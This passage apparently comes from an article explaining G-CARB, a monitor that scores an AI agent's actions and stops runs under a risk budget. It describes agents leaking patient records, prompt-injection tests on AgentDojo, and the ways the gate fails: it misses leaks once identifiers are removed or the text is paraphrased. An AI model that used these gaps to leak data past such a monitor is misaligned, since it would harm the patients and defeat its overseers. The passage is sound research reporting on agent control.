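Suppose the agent reads a patient's record, copies part of it into a note and uploads the note to an outside server. The score starts at 0.05. The upload adds 0.25 because it is an external action and 0.07 because it is risky. The earlier private record adds 0.10, and the path from that record to the upload adds 0.52, for a total of 0.99. If the agent uploads the pharmacy's opening hours instead, the score is 0.37. A scorer that received the whole history would give that upload 0.63, because it would add 0.26 for the unrelated patient record.

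A separate harm ledger covers everything the agent has done, regardless of which records the scorer receives. It lists privacy leaks and harmful financial, irreversible, social or security-related actions. A run has a loss of 1 if any of these occurred before the agent stopped, and 0 otherwise. Later repairs don't change the loss.

The risk budget α is the share of runs that may contain such harm. To choose a threshold, Yu and colleagues replay n recorded runs and count how many would have caused harm before each possible threshold stopped them. They pick the highest threshold that satisfies

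(1 + number of harmful runs)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 is the imaginary bad case from conformal risk control. With 492 runs and a budget of 5%, at most 23 runs may be harmful. A higher threshold can only let a run continue longer, so harm never decreases as the threshold rises. The average risk then stays within the budget if future runs resemble the recorded ones, even if the actions within a run depend strongly on each other.

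Limiting the share of harmful actions would be much weaker than limiting the share of runs that cause harm. If each run has 20 actions and exactly one of them is harmful, only 5% of actions are harmful, even though every run causes harm.

### What the gate cost

Yu and colleagues tested G-CARB on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which tool results can contain planted instructions. They collected 984 runs from each of two models, which have 14 billion parameters each and are far weaker than today's best. They randomly split the runs in half 200 times, each time using one half for calibration and the other for testing.

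Without a gate, 13.3% of runs by one model, Qwen2.5, contained harm. With a comparison method that set a 5% budget for harmful actions, only 2.7% of actions were harmful, but 13.3% of runs still contained harm. G-CARB, which applied the 5% budget to runs, reduced the share of runs containing harm to 3.5%.

G-CARB also let Qwen2.5 complete more tasks than a gate that scored the whole history. The advantage was 10.2 percentage points with a 5% budget and 2.9 points with a 10% budget. But a control that gave the scorer the same number of records, chosen at random, did about as well. The benefit therefore seems to have come from showing the scorer less, not from finding the right connections. The control's results for Qwen2.5 also show what the gate cost:

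| Risk budget | Harmful runs | Runs stopped | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 33% | 26.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 52% | 16.8% |
| 2.5% | 2.2% | 98% | 0.8% |

With a 5% budget, the gate prevented harm in about 10 of every 100 runs, and the agent completed about 27 fewer tasks. Some of those tasks would have involved harm, and a person might have finished others. For the second model, Qwen3, the gate stopped 99% of runs at the same budget.

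The graph did help in artificial tests. One test had 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs, such as ones that read a private record and then sent only public information. Every gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while the gate given the whole history stopped a third of them and the gate given random records stopped two thirds.

These tests suited G-CARB because the leaks left identifiers and matching text, which are the kinds of links it looks for. When the researchers removed both, G-CARB found none of the leaks and the harm rate returned to what it was without a gate. G-CARB could also miss a leak if an agent paraphrases a patient's record.

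In a small live check with Qwen2.5, the gate stopped 22 of 48 runs with planted instructions (46%) and 7 of 16 runs without them (44%), so it interrupted ordinary work about as often as attacks.

The guarantee also covers only harm that the ledger records, and nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors. For a conversation, someone would have to define which combinations of replies count as harm. A program can recognise a copied phone number, but it has nothing similar to detect when a customer grows more confident in a false belief.

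Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose the pharmacy's agent has cancelled a patient's old prescription and is about to order the replacement when the gate stops it. Completing both actions would have been harmless, but now the patient has no medicine until someone takes over. Yu and colleagues didn't measure what happened after a handover. The pharmacy could avoid this problem by having the agent order the replacement first, or by making the two actions a single item on its menu.
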